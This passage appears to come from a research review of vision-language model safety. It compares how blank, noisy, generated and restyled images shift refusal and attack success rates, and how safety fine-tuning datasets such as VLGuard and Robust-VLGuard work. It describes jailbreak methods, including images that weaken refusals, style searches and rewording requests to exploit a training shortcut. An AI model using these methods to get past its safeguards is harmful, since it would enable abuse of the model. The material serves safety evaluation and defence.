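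The comparisons also use different baselines. Wang and colleagues compare a noisy image with a clean one and have no text-only condition. On VLSafe, adding any image raised the unsafe rate sharply, and noise made little further difference. On JailbreakLLMs, noise raised the unsafe rate by 2 to 5 points compared with the photograph on all three models, similar to the 2.4-point rise for LLaVA-1.5 on RealToxicityPrompts. The evidence for LLaVA-1.5 is consistent with a large effect from adding an image and a small, variable one from noise.

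### Whether newer models still react to an empty picture

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its extreme reaction does not seem typical of later models. As a control, Chen and colleagues gave a harmless photograph and the same 313 harmful requests to four other models as well as GPT-4o.

| Model | ASR, text only (%) | ASR, harmless photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
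| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 |

The photograph raised ASR only on the GLM model, by about seven requests out of 313, which could be chance. An effect like LLaVA-1.5's would have been obvious. This control used photographs, not blank or noisy images, but MMJailBench tested both of those and found that they also made little difference on average.

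Two studies from 2026 tested blank images model by model, and their conclusions differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured how often ten open models refused 472 harmful requests. A blank image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points on seven of them. On the other three, the rate fell from 79.2% to 71.8% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 90.7% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and rose from 85.6% to 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B. The researchers conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text.

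Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call that conclusion incorrect. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both off and on, giving 22 settings. Each model received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a plain white image. The image clearly changed the overall tendency to refuse in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The table shows the fourteen largest changes, as percentages of requests refused.

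| Model | Harmful, text | Harmful, blank | Harmless, text | Harmless, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser with a blank image** | | | | |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 3.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | 93.9 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 20.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 61.8 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 77.1 | 60.7 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 | 93.4 | 50.8 | 27.8 |
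| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 95.4 | 89.6 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| **Stricter with a blank image** | | | | |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 | 89.2 | 5.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1 | 96.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 | 92.5 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 72.5 | 86.1 | 8.6 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 | 98.5 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
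| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | 87.2 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 94.0 | 97.6 | 46.9 | 61.3 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both tested InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and for each model their estimates of the blank image's effect on harmful requests differ by less than 5 points. Much of what Zhang and colleagues add comes from harmless requests, where refusal rates can rise further, and from models the other study did not include, such as MiMo-VL and Pixtral.

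The results also fit the control by Chen and colleagues, which included Qwen3-VL-8B and a small Gemma 3. Both families mostly became stricter with an image. Only a GLM model's attack success rate rose, and GLM-4.6V-Flash became less strict in reasoning mode.

A blank image no longer multiplies unsafe answers as it did on LLaVA-1.5, but it still lowered refusals of harmful requests by 16 to 24 points on MiMo-VL, Pixtral and GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on. The increase in harm is at most that large, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. On Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, which are among the newest models in the test, the overall shift was small or unclear. There is less evidence on hosted models, since Zhang and colleagues tested only open ones.

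### A moved threshold

Testing harmless requests as well makes it possible to tell whether an image blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless, as *VLM-GUARD* suggests, or makes the model more or less willing to refuse anything. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

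d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The quantity d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. A higher refusal threshold, c, means the model refuses less overall.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean, a version released with the safety dataset VLGuard, H is 0.618 and F is 0.209 without an image, which gives a d′ of about 1.11 and a threshold of about 0.25. With the blank image, H falls to 0.293 and F to 0.048. The threshold rises to about 1.10, but d′ barely changes, at 1.12, so the model separates the two kinds of request as well as before but refuses both less often.

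That result is evidence against the blurring account for this LLaVA version, but the account may hold elsewhere. On Pixtral-12B, refusals of harmful requests fell by half while refusals of harmless ones stayed near 4%, so d′ dropped sharply. Overall, d′ fell in eight of the 22 settings, rose in three and showed no clear change in 11.

Several controls suggest that the mere presence of an image weakens refusals. On most models, a photograph moved the threshold about as far as a blank image did, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings. Another control replaced the image with filler text of the same token count. On LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean, the filler lowered refusals only slightly, so added length probably does not explain that model's reaction. This test covered 15 settings with a clear shift. In 4 of them, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more, so length may matter on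 those models.

In 19 settings, the blank image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so the image could not change how they had already processed the request, yet the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those settings. On MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When the researchers blocked everything after the image from using its tokens, refusals rose to 96.0%. At least on this model, the image seems to affect the decision to answer rather than how the request is processed.

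In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the average displacement that a blank image causes in the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that becomes stricter with images. When they added this displacement to 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. With a random displacement of the same size, there were 39 refusals. The shift therefore influences the decision, but on this model it pushes towards refusal. The representation-shift account, in which images move hidden states out of the region where the backbone learned to refuse, can explain why LLaVA-1.5 became less safe but not why many newer models become stricter.

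Nobody has established why a blank image weakens refusals in some models and strengthens them in others, but a comparison of two LLaVA versions suggests that training matters. LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean and Mixed share an architecture, but Mixed's training data also includes VLGuard's safety examples, which include images. A blank image lowered Clean's refusals of harmful requests by 32.5 points and raised Mixed's by about 8.

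## Generated images and art styles

A model's response to an image might depend on the image's style as well as its content. For example, a model that refuses to help with an activity shown in a photograph might help when the same activity appears in a pencil sketch. Comparing photographs with images from Stable Diffusion (SD) usually can't settle this, because the two sets show different things. *Reading Scene States* (November 2026) comes closer with SceneSafetyBench, a benchmark that shows each scene in five versions.

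### One scene in five versions

The researchers collected 75 images from the web of situations connected with a harmful aim. In 25 the activity has not begun, in 25 it is under way, and in 25 only the outcome is visible. Each image comes with a question that does not state the aim, so the model has to infer from the picture what help the user wants. A harmless equivalent would be a photograph of flour, yeast and a bowl with the question "What should happen next?"

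The researchers then used GPT-Image-2, an image generator, to redraw every image in four styles: pixel art, pencil sketch, oil painting and film noir (the stark black-and-white look of 1940s crime films). They kept the question for each image the same. Including the originals, this gave 375 image-question pairs.

GPT-4o-mini rated the answers of eight models on three scales: harmfulness (1 to 10), how well the answer served the harmful aim (1 to 5), and how detailed it was (1 to 5). An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on all three. For harmfulness, 3 out of 10 is a low threshold, which may partly explain the high attack success rates (ASR) below, but the threshold is the same for every style. In a check of 50 answers from InternVL3.5-8B, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

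| Model | Original | Pixel art | Pencil sketch | Oil painting | Film noir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.3 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 73.3 | 69.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.3 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
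| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.0 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| **Mean** | **61.5** | **57.0** | **59.7** | **57.0** | **61.7** |

Mean ASR differed by less than five points between styles, and no style had the highest ASR on every model. Film noir had the highest on Gemini 3.5 Flash but one of the lowest on Claude Haiku 4.5. Mean ASR varied more with the subject of the scene. It was 64.4% for scenes before the activity and 55.9% for scenes of the outcome, although the tasks in the two groups also differed.

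ASR varied much more on some models than the means did. On GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 64.0% with the originals to between 50.7% and 53.3% with the redrawn versions, and on Gemini 3.5 Flash it ranged from 60.0% to 74.7%.

### Which differences could be chance

Each cell in the table comes from 75 scenes, so a single scene is worth 1.3 points. If p is the underlying success rate and n the number of scenes, the standard error of a cell is

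√(p(1 − p) / n)

A cell with p = 0.6 and n = 75 has a standard error of about 5.7 points. The difference between two independent cells of this kind has a standard error of about 8 points, so it would have to reach almost 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Every difference between styles in the table, including Gemini's 14.7 points, is smaller than that and could be due to chance.

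This standard is too strict because the cells aren't independent. All five versions use the same scenes, so a scene that a model readily refuses tends to lower all five rates. The comparison between two styles therefore depends only on the scenes where their outcomes differ.

Some outcomes would change even if the image stayed the same, since models choose their words partly at random. Chen and colleagues measured this on Gemma-3-4B by giving it identical inputs several times. Two answers to the same input got different verdicts 10% to 12% of the time. At a rate of 11%, about 8 of the 75 scenes would change between two runs. The difference between the runs would then have a standard error of

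√8.25 / 75 ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points, and chance would produce a difference of 8 points or more less than 5% of the time. This threshold is only approximate, since it comes from another model and another kind of image. It also applies only to these 75 scenes, and a claim about scenes in general would need a larger difference.

There are ten pairs of styles for each model, or 80 in total. In 66 of them the difference is below 8 points, so chance could easily explain it. Eight of the remaining 14 pairs are from Luna or Gemini. The other six, from Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 3, are weak evidence of an effect, since about four of 80 comparisons would pass a 5% threshold by chance.

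Luna's fall in harmful answers is probably real. It gave harmful answers for 48 of the original scenes and for 38 to 40 in each of the four redrawn styles. These four comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same result for the originals, and an unusually high result there would make all four look like falls. But Luna's fall averaged 12.3 points across the redrawn styles, while the average changes for the other seven models ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.0. Even for the most extreme of eight models, a fall so far outside this range is unlikely to be chance.

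Gemini's result is less certain. Its 14.7-point gap is between the highest and lowest of five results, which is always larger than the gap between two styles chosen in advance. If style had no effect, the five results would still spread by about 13 points on average under the strict calculation and about 6 under the looser one. Running every scene several times would show which calculation is more accurate.

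### What redrawing changes besides style

Even if Luna's fall is real, it doesn't show that art styles make the model safer. Its results for the four redrawn versions lie within three points of one another, although pixel art and film noir look very different. GPT-Image-2 produced all four versions, so redrawing itself may have caused the fall. Redrawing each image in its original style would test this.

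Redrawing may have lowered Luna's ASR by blurring or removing details that the question depends on. Luna's answers scored 3.97 on average for serving the harmful aim with the original images, and between 3.52 and 3.73 with the redrawn ones. Their harmfulness score hardly changed for pixel art and film noir. This would fit a model that misread the scene more often, rather than one that recognised the harm more often. Six of the other seven models also scored lower for serving the harmful aim with redrawn images, though usually only slightly. These averages leave out requests that a provider's filter blocked, but the ASR counts them as failures, so more blocking of redrawn images could also have lowered Luna's ASR.

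Luna might also have become more reluctant to answer any question about a drawing, even a harmless one. SceneSafetyBench can't be used to test this because it has no harmless scenes. The possibility is realistic because a blank image moved refusals of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction in 14 of the 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

An older experiment shows how easily redrawing an image can alter its content. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that label images as safe or unsafe. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each of 40 violent or sexual photographs into an oil painting at six strengths, and also made three versions of each photograph as a grid of smaller pictures. After checking by hand whether the original content was still there, they kept only 17 photographs with their variations. GPT-Image-2 is much newer and probably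 preserves more, but a similar check on SceneSafetyBench would make the benchmark's results easier to interpret.

Style affected the classifiers even in images whose content had been checked. Qu and colleagues tested three classifiers trained only on real images, and accuracy generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger. The researchers had chosen photographs that the classifiers already labelled correctly, so accuracy could only fall, but this selection alone would not explain why it fell further with stronger effects.

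Style affects VLMs less, perhaps because they learn from a wider range of pictures. In the main part of *UnsafeBench*, where the real and generated images were not matched for content, OpenAI's GPT-4V detected unsafe images about equally well in both groups. Its F1 scores, which combine missed images and false alarms, were 0.712 for real images and 0.707 for generated ones. Style also made little difference in safety training. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), twelve versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each trained on images in a single style, had ASRs between 11.2% and 13.7%.

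### Separating origin from relatedness

The shuffling experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how to separate a generated image's origin from its relatedness to the request. Before showing the twelve-tile pictures to any model, the researchers measured several properties of the versions with different filler tiles:

| Filler tiles | Origin | Pixel entropy (bits) | JPEG size (KB) | Similarity to request |
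|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random pixels | 5.97 | 166.3 | 0.197 |
| Unrelated photographs | Web photographs | 6.40 | 131.1 | 0.187 |
| Matching scenes | SD 3.5 | 6.62 | 114.6 | 0.254 |
| Shuffled scenes | SD 3.5 | 6.62 | 114.7 | 0.196 |

Pixel entropy measures how varied an image's pixel values are, and JPEG size is the image's file size after compression. The similarity score comes from CLIP. The shuffled scenes are the same images as the matching scenes, but each is paired with a different request.

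The researchers attribute a difference in ASR to a property only if no other measured property changed between the two conditions. If several changed, they call the difference "jointly attributed" and don't divide it among them. All four columns of the table change between photographs and matching scenes, so a higher ASR with matching scenes could come from their origin, their relatedness to the request or their visual detail. Only the similarity to the request changes noticeably between matching and shuffled scenes, so the researchers can attribute the 12-point fall in ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B, from about 23% to 11%, to relatedness.

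The rule covers only properties that someone thought to measure. On Gemma-3-4B, ASR was 60% when the filler photographs had white padding and 41% when the tiles were forced into squares without it. No property in the table was meant to capture padding, yet this gap is larger than the effect of relatedness on Qwen3-VL-8B. The shuffling experiment largely avoids this problem because every generated scene appears once in each condition. Even unmeasured features of the scenes are therefore the same overall, and only the pairing of scenes with requests differs.

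A second part of the rule, which rules out a property as an explanation if it moves in the opposite direction to ASR, is less convincing. For instance, JPEG size falls from noise to photographs to matching scenes, while ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B rises. This excludes JPEG size only if we assume that larger files would be more dangerous, but smaller files could equally be more dangerous. The shuffling result doesn't depend on this assumption. The researchers also say they chose the rule after collecting the data, so a new experiment with the rule fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

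Another possible explanation for the effect of shuffling is that the mismatched pictures made the model more cautious. The shuffled scenes still show harmful subjects, and 84% of requests received a scene from a different category of harm, so a request about fraud might have come with a violent picture. When the researchers shuffled scenes only within each category, ASR still fell, by about 9 points, so a clash between categories explains at most a small part of the effect. They did not test generated scenes with harmless subjects, which would show whether an unrelated but harmful picture makes the model more cautious.

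### Results on other models

The next table shows ASR in per cent for five models, with one answer per request.

| Model | Unrelated photographs | Shuffled scenes | Matching scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 27 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24 | 17 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 60 | 66 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86 | 81 | 84 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46 | 55 | 57 |

On the models other than Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was only two to six points higher for matching scenes than for shuffled ones, and the main experiment could reliably detect only effects of about six to ten points. The differences are all in the same direction, which would fit a small general effect, but the data can't establish one. A repeat on Qwen3-VL-8B with 119 requests from another dataset gave 34% for matching scenes and 28% for shuffled ones, again in the expected direction, but the sample was too small for a difference of this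 size to be significant.

Chen and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 but draw no conclusion from its results. The provider's interface returned no usable answer to 42% of requests with matching scenes, 1% of those with shuffled scenes and 100% of those with noise. The ASR for noise was therefore zero, but this does not show that the model handles noise safely, because there were no usable answers to judge.

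The first two columns of results come closest to testing whether an image's origin matters, since neither the photographs nor the shuffled generated scenes relate to the request. The generated scenes had a lower ASR than the photographs on Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V but a much higher one on Gemma-3-4B, so generated images aren't consistently more dangerous. The comparison is confounded, however, because the generated scenes show harmful subjects and the photographs mostly don't, and the two sets also differ in entropy and JPEG size.

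A further experiment on Gemma-3-4B suggests that using images that come from photographs is not enough to keep ASR low. With sharp photographs as filler, ASR was 41%. It rose to 55% when the researchers heavily blurred the same photographs, and to 61% when they scrambled them in a way that kept some of their overall statistics but left nothing recognisable. ASR was 58% with plain colour and 73% with noise. Recognisable content seems to have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the generated scenes were also recognisable and had an ASR of 60% or more.

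The effect of relatedness on Qwen3-VL-8B is also about four times as large as the gap between Stable Diffusion images and photographs in JailBreakV-28K. That gap is therefore not evidence that an image is more dangerous because it was generated.

### Unclear pictures and deliberately chosen styles

A related picture can only contribute to a harmful answer if the model can recognise what it shows. *Dressed in Authority* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) remade images from MM-SafetyBench with a stronger diffusion model, and GPT-4.1 still judged that 70.2% of them did not clearly convey the intended harm. The low ASR with SD images may therefore be partly due to unclear pictures, which supports the earlier suspicion about why typographic images had a much higher ASR in that benchmark.

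Changing an image can raise ASR by weakening refusals, or lower it by making the picture unclear. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why does weak-OOD help?*, propose that a mild change leaves the image's harmful intent readable but takes the image outside what safety training covered, so the model understands the request and no longer refuses it. Stronger changes would also keep the model from recognising the intent, and ASR would fall again.

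Their experiments changed the arrangement or composition of images, not their artistic style, so it is uncertain whether the proposal extends to styles. In SceneSafetyBench, the redrawn scenes did not have a higher ASR on average than the originals. One might expect a higher ASR if the proposal did extend to styles, since most of the redrawn scenes remained understandable enough to produce harmful answers. Either safety training already covered these styles, or the loss of detail cancelled out any weakening of refusals.

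However, an attacker doesn't have to use a typical style. *Adversarial Style Optimization* (2026) reports that an automated search can find styles that weaken refusals while keeping the content understandable. SceneSafetyBench tests the same four preselected styles on every model, so its small average differences don't rule out a large effect from a style chosen to work against a particular model.

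## Safety training and the images it includes

LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean and Mixed, the two versions whose refusals moved in opposite directions with a blank image, both come from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024). To produce Clean, the researchers used a classifier to find harmful material in LLaVA's image training data and retrained the model without the 247 samples it flagged. Clean was somewhat safer than the original but still answered 22.5% of a set of unsafe text questions, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna, the language model it is built on. Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that adding vision to a language model weakens its safety even when the training data are safe. Removing harmful examples is therefore not enough, so developers also add examples of refusals, a method called safety fine-tuning that was used to make Mixed.

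### What VLGuard teaches

VLGuard, a safety training dataset built by Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 training images. Each example contains an image, an instruction and the answer the model should learn to give. The 1,023 harmless images each appear twice, once with a harmless instruction and a normal answer, and once with a harmful instruction and a refusal. For instance, a photograph of a parked car might appear with a question about its colour and again with a request for help stealing it. The 977 harmful images each appear once, with an answer that explains what is wrong. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and answers for all of the roughly 3,000 examples. The images come from five existing collections, which cover private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, dangerous objects and bad advertisements. None of the five is a collection of blank, noisy or diffusion-generated images.

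A model that trains only on refusals may start to refuse everything, so developers add ordinary examples. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the quantity that training minimises as

ℓᵤ(θ; Dᵤ) + γ ℓᵣ(θ; Dᵣ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, Dᵤ for the unsafe examples with their refusals, and Dᵣ for the ordinary examples. Each ℓ measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers, and γ sets how much the ordinary examples count.

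Zong and colleagues tried two fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning updates the existing weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains small matrices added to them. Both gave nearly the same attack success rates (ASR). The researchers also varied when the model trained on VLGuard. Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the original image training. Post-hoc fine-tuning trains a finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which takes less than an hour on two GPUs for the 7B model.

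The table shows post-hoc results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three numeric columns give the ASR in per cent, which counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that the model answered.

| Safety data | Harmful request, harmless image | Harmful image | FigStep | Harmless questions answered |
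|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 72.6 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Text-only examples, plus 5,000 ordinary ones | 85.1 | 56.6 | 87.0 | not given |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5 | 0.0 | not given | 41.6 |
| VLGuard, plus 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 80.8 |

Training on text-only safety examples worked well for requests without an image but hardly helped for requests with one. This fits the idea that refusals learned from text do not fully carry over to inputs with images. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image, because VLGuard's harmful requests also refer to what the picture shows.

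VLGuard's refusals carried over to a subject left out of training. The researchers trained a model on 500 images with every privacy example removed, and its attack success rate on harmful images about privacy still fell to zero. But the test images came from the same five collections as the training images, so these results don't show whether the refusals carry over to unfamiliar kinds of images.

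### Whether refusals depend on the look of the images

Safety training can teach a model a spurious correlation between how an image looks and whether to refuse. If most training images that call for a refusal are memes, whether an image looks like a meme predicts the right response almost as well as whether the request is harmful. The model might then refuse harmless memes and comply when a harmful request comes with a blank canvas.

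VLGuard's training data partly prevents a model from learning to refuse based on an image's appearance. Each harmless image appears with both a normal answer and a refusal, so the model cannot choose between them from the image alone. The harmful images are not paired this way, so the model could still learn to refuse whenever an image looks like them.

Chen, Yao and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in the wording of requests. In VLGuard, certain opening words appear mostly in harmless questions and others mostly in harmful ones. Rewording harmful requests to begin with a typically harmless opening raised the Mixed model's ASR from near zero to 29% with one attempt, and to about 90% with many. Other paraphrases remained ineffective. Giving harmless questions a typically harmful opening made the model refuse them. A similar dependence on the look of images is plausible, but these results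 don't show it because they concern only wording.

The blank and noisy images used by Liu, Shang and colleagues offer a partial test. The researchers gave VLGuard-trained models the same kinds of requests that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered unsafely more than half the time on VLSafe and about a quarter of the time on JailbreakLLMs. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after training.

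| Requests | Model | Photograph | Blank | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 7B, mixed | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| VLSafe | 7B, post-hoc | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| VLSafe | 13B, mixed | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VLSafe | 13B, post-hoc | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| JailbreakLLMs | 7B, mixed | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| JailbreakLLMs | 7B, post-hoc | 2.27 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| JailbreakLLMs | 13B, mixed | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
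| JailbreakLLMs | 13B, post-hoc | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Every rate is below 3%, and blank or noisy images never raised the rate by more than half a percentage point over photographs. The largest gap was about two points, for the 7B mixed model on VLSafe, where photographs had the higher rate. If refusals had depended on memes or advertisements, the models should have refused less often when given blank images. So for direct harmful requests, the training worked on images unlike any in VLGuard.

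Part of this safety comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. In the blank-image tests by Zhang and colleagues, the Mixed model also refused 71.9% of the harmless requests that sound risky. Its d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, comes to about 1.10, compared with 1.12 for Clean. On those requests, VLGuard lowered the threshold for refusing without making the model better at telling harmful from harmless.

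### Adding noise and unrelated pictures

Wang, Zuo and colleagues, who found that Gaussian noise makes several models' language more toxic, saw two gaps in VLGuard. It has no noisy images, and its pictures always relate to the request. They built Robust-VLGuard to fill both gaps:

1. They took 1,000 safety examples at random from VLGuard, in which the image matches the text.
2. They added 1,000 examples from a text-only safety dataset, paired half of them with random photographs from COCO and left the other half without an image.
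3. They added 4,467 general instructions on everyday images, charts, mathematics, spatial reasoning and longer writing. GPT-4V expanded answers that were too brief.
4. During training, they added Gaussian noise to images with a probability of 70%. The standard deviation was random, between 0.01 and 0.15 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 for three epochs (passes through the data) and used LoRA to change only the vision encoder. For MiniGPT-4, they also trained the linear projector.

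This choice of weights limits what the model can learn. The encoder receives the picture but not the request, so it can't learn to recognise a harmful request, only to produce visual tokens that make the unchanged backbone more cautious. Inputs without an image don't pass through the encoder, so the 500 text-only examples could not have trained it unless the software supplied a placeholder picture. For the same reason, the training should not change the model's answers to text-only requests.

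The next table compares the original models with versions trained on each dataset. ASR is the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, and utility is the MM-Vet score.

| Model | Safety data | ASR, clean | ASR, noisy | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 50.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | VLGuard | 27.7 | 39.9 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
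| InternVL2-8B | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57.7 | 60.1 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | 50.3 | 52.3 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6 | 42.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 34.8 | 44.1 | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | VLGuard | 41.3 | 43.7 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0 | 16.5 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

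Training on Robust-VLGuard gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) on noisy images than training on VLGuard for all three models, though VLGuard did slightly better on clean images for InternVL2. Noise raised InternVL2's ASR by 12.2 points after training on VLGuard, compared with 6.7 points before any safety training. Safety training can therefore make a model safer overall but more sensitive to noise.

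VLGuard also caused a large loss of utility. The paper reports that InternVL2 lost 7.0 points on clean images, but the scores it lists fall from 59.9 to 42.9, a loss of 17.0. With Robust-VLGuard, the same model lost 3.7 points. The refusals may not explain all of VLGuard's loss, because the 5,000 ordinary examples in that run came from LLaVA's training data and may have taught InternVL2 a poorer style of answering. LLaVA itself lost only 4.2 points with VLGuard.

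The noise added to the test images had a standard deviation of 0.1, well within the training range. The table is therefore evidence only about noise levels covered in training, and results might differ for stronger noise or a blank image.

### Why VLGuard succeeds in one test and fails in another

LLaVA trained on VLGuard gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time in tests by Liu, Shang and colleagues, but its attack success rate (ASR) in the table above was over 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rate to VLGuard having no examples in which the image is unrelated to the prompt, as it is in their test.

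Mismatch between image and request cannot alone explain the failure. A blank image doesn't match any request, and the VLSafe requests make sense without their pictures, yet VLGuard-trained models refused nearly all of them.

The two results differ more in their tasks than in their images. VLSafe tests whether a model helps with harmful requests, while RealToxicityPrompts tests whether it produces toxic language. This difference could also explain the conflicting results on noise in undefended models. VLGuard teaches a model to refuse instructions, but the unfinished sentences in RealToxicityPrompts may not contain any. The two results are therefore compatible, and the 50% figure shouldn't count as evidence that unrelated or noisy images stop VLGuard-trained models from refusing. Running both tasks on the same model with the same images would show whether mismatch plays any part.

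### Noise or mismatched pairs

Robust-VLGuard changes several things at once, so its lower ASR could come from the noise, the mismatched pairs or something else. Wang and colleagues explain the role of noise with an approximation. If L is the training loss for an image I, η is noise with standard deviation σ, and tr(∇²L) measures how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change, then

E[L(I + η)] ≈ L(I) + (σ²/2) · tr(∇²L)

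The noise averages to zero, so the first-order term disappears and only the curvature term remains. Training on noisy images therefore favours weights for which small pixel changes make little difference.

Noise training should narrow the gap in ASR between clean and noisy images, but not necessarily lower the ASR on clean ones. A model that is equally toxic with both would also have no gap. Compared with VLGuard, Robust-VLGuard lowered MiniGPT-4's ASR by 27.2 points on noisy images and 25.3 points on clean ones, so most of that improvement has no obvious connection with noise. InternVL2's ASR fell by 5.4 points on noisy images and rose by 2.2 on clean ones, as one would expect if noise training caused the change. LLaVA lies in between, with falls of 10.0 points on noisy images and 6.7 on clean ones.

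The mismatched pairs are a plausible cause of the gains on clean images. They train the encoder to make the model more cautious even when the photograph is irrelevant, as it is in the toxicity test. Their text comes from the same source as the text-only examples that barely helped Zong and colleagues' model when an image was present, so attaching photographs may have made those examples effective. But the gains could also come from differences between the two datasets' general instructions or, at least for LLaVA, from differences in which weights were trained.

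An ablation, in which researchers remove one ingredient at a time, could show what the noise and the mismatched pairs each contribute. Wang and colleagues ran two ablations on InternVL2, but neither removed these ingredients. The first varied the ratio of general to safety examples from 4:1 to 4:4. More safety data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and slightly reduced utility, with little change beyond 4:3. The second varied the training from one to four epochs, and longer training lowered the ASR with almost no effect on utility. A direct test would compare four otherwise identical models, trained with both ingredients, each one alone, and neither.

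### Training on a single art style

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (March 2026) tests more directly whether the look of the training images matters. It trains a model to answer neutral questions, such as what a scene shows, about generated pictures of threatening situations, and uses no refusals. The researchers expected that repeatedly seeing such pictures would make the model more cautious. They froze the vision encoder and trained the language backbone, the opposite of Robust-VLGuard.

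In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained twelve times, each time on 50 images in a single style. Without this training, the FigStep attack succeeded 35.6% of the time. With it, the success rate ranged from 11.2% after training on the style labelled "artistic" to 13.7% after training on technical illustrations. Photorealistic images gave 12.8% and abstract ones 12.6%. The differences between styles are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

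The experiment varies the style of the training images but not of the test images. FigStep's images always show written words, so the results don't show whether a model trained on photographs would be equally safe with oil paintings. They do suggest that developers don't need to search for the best training style.

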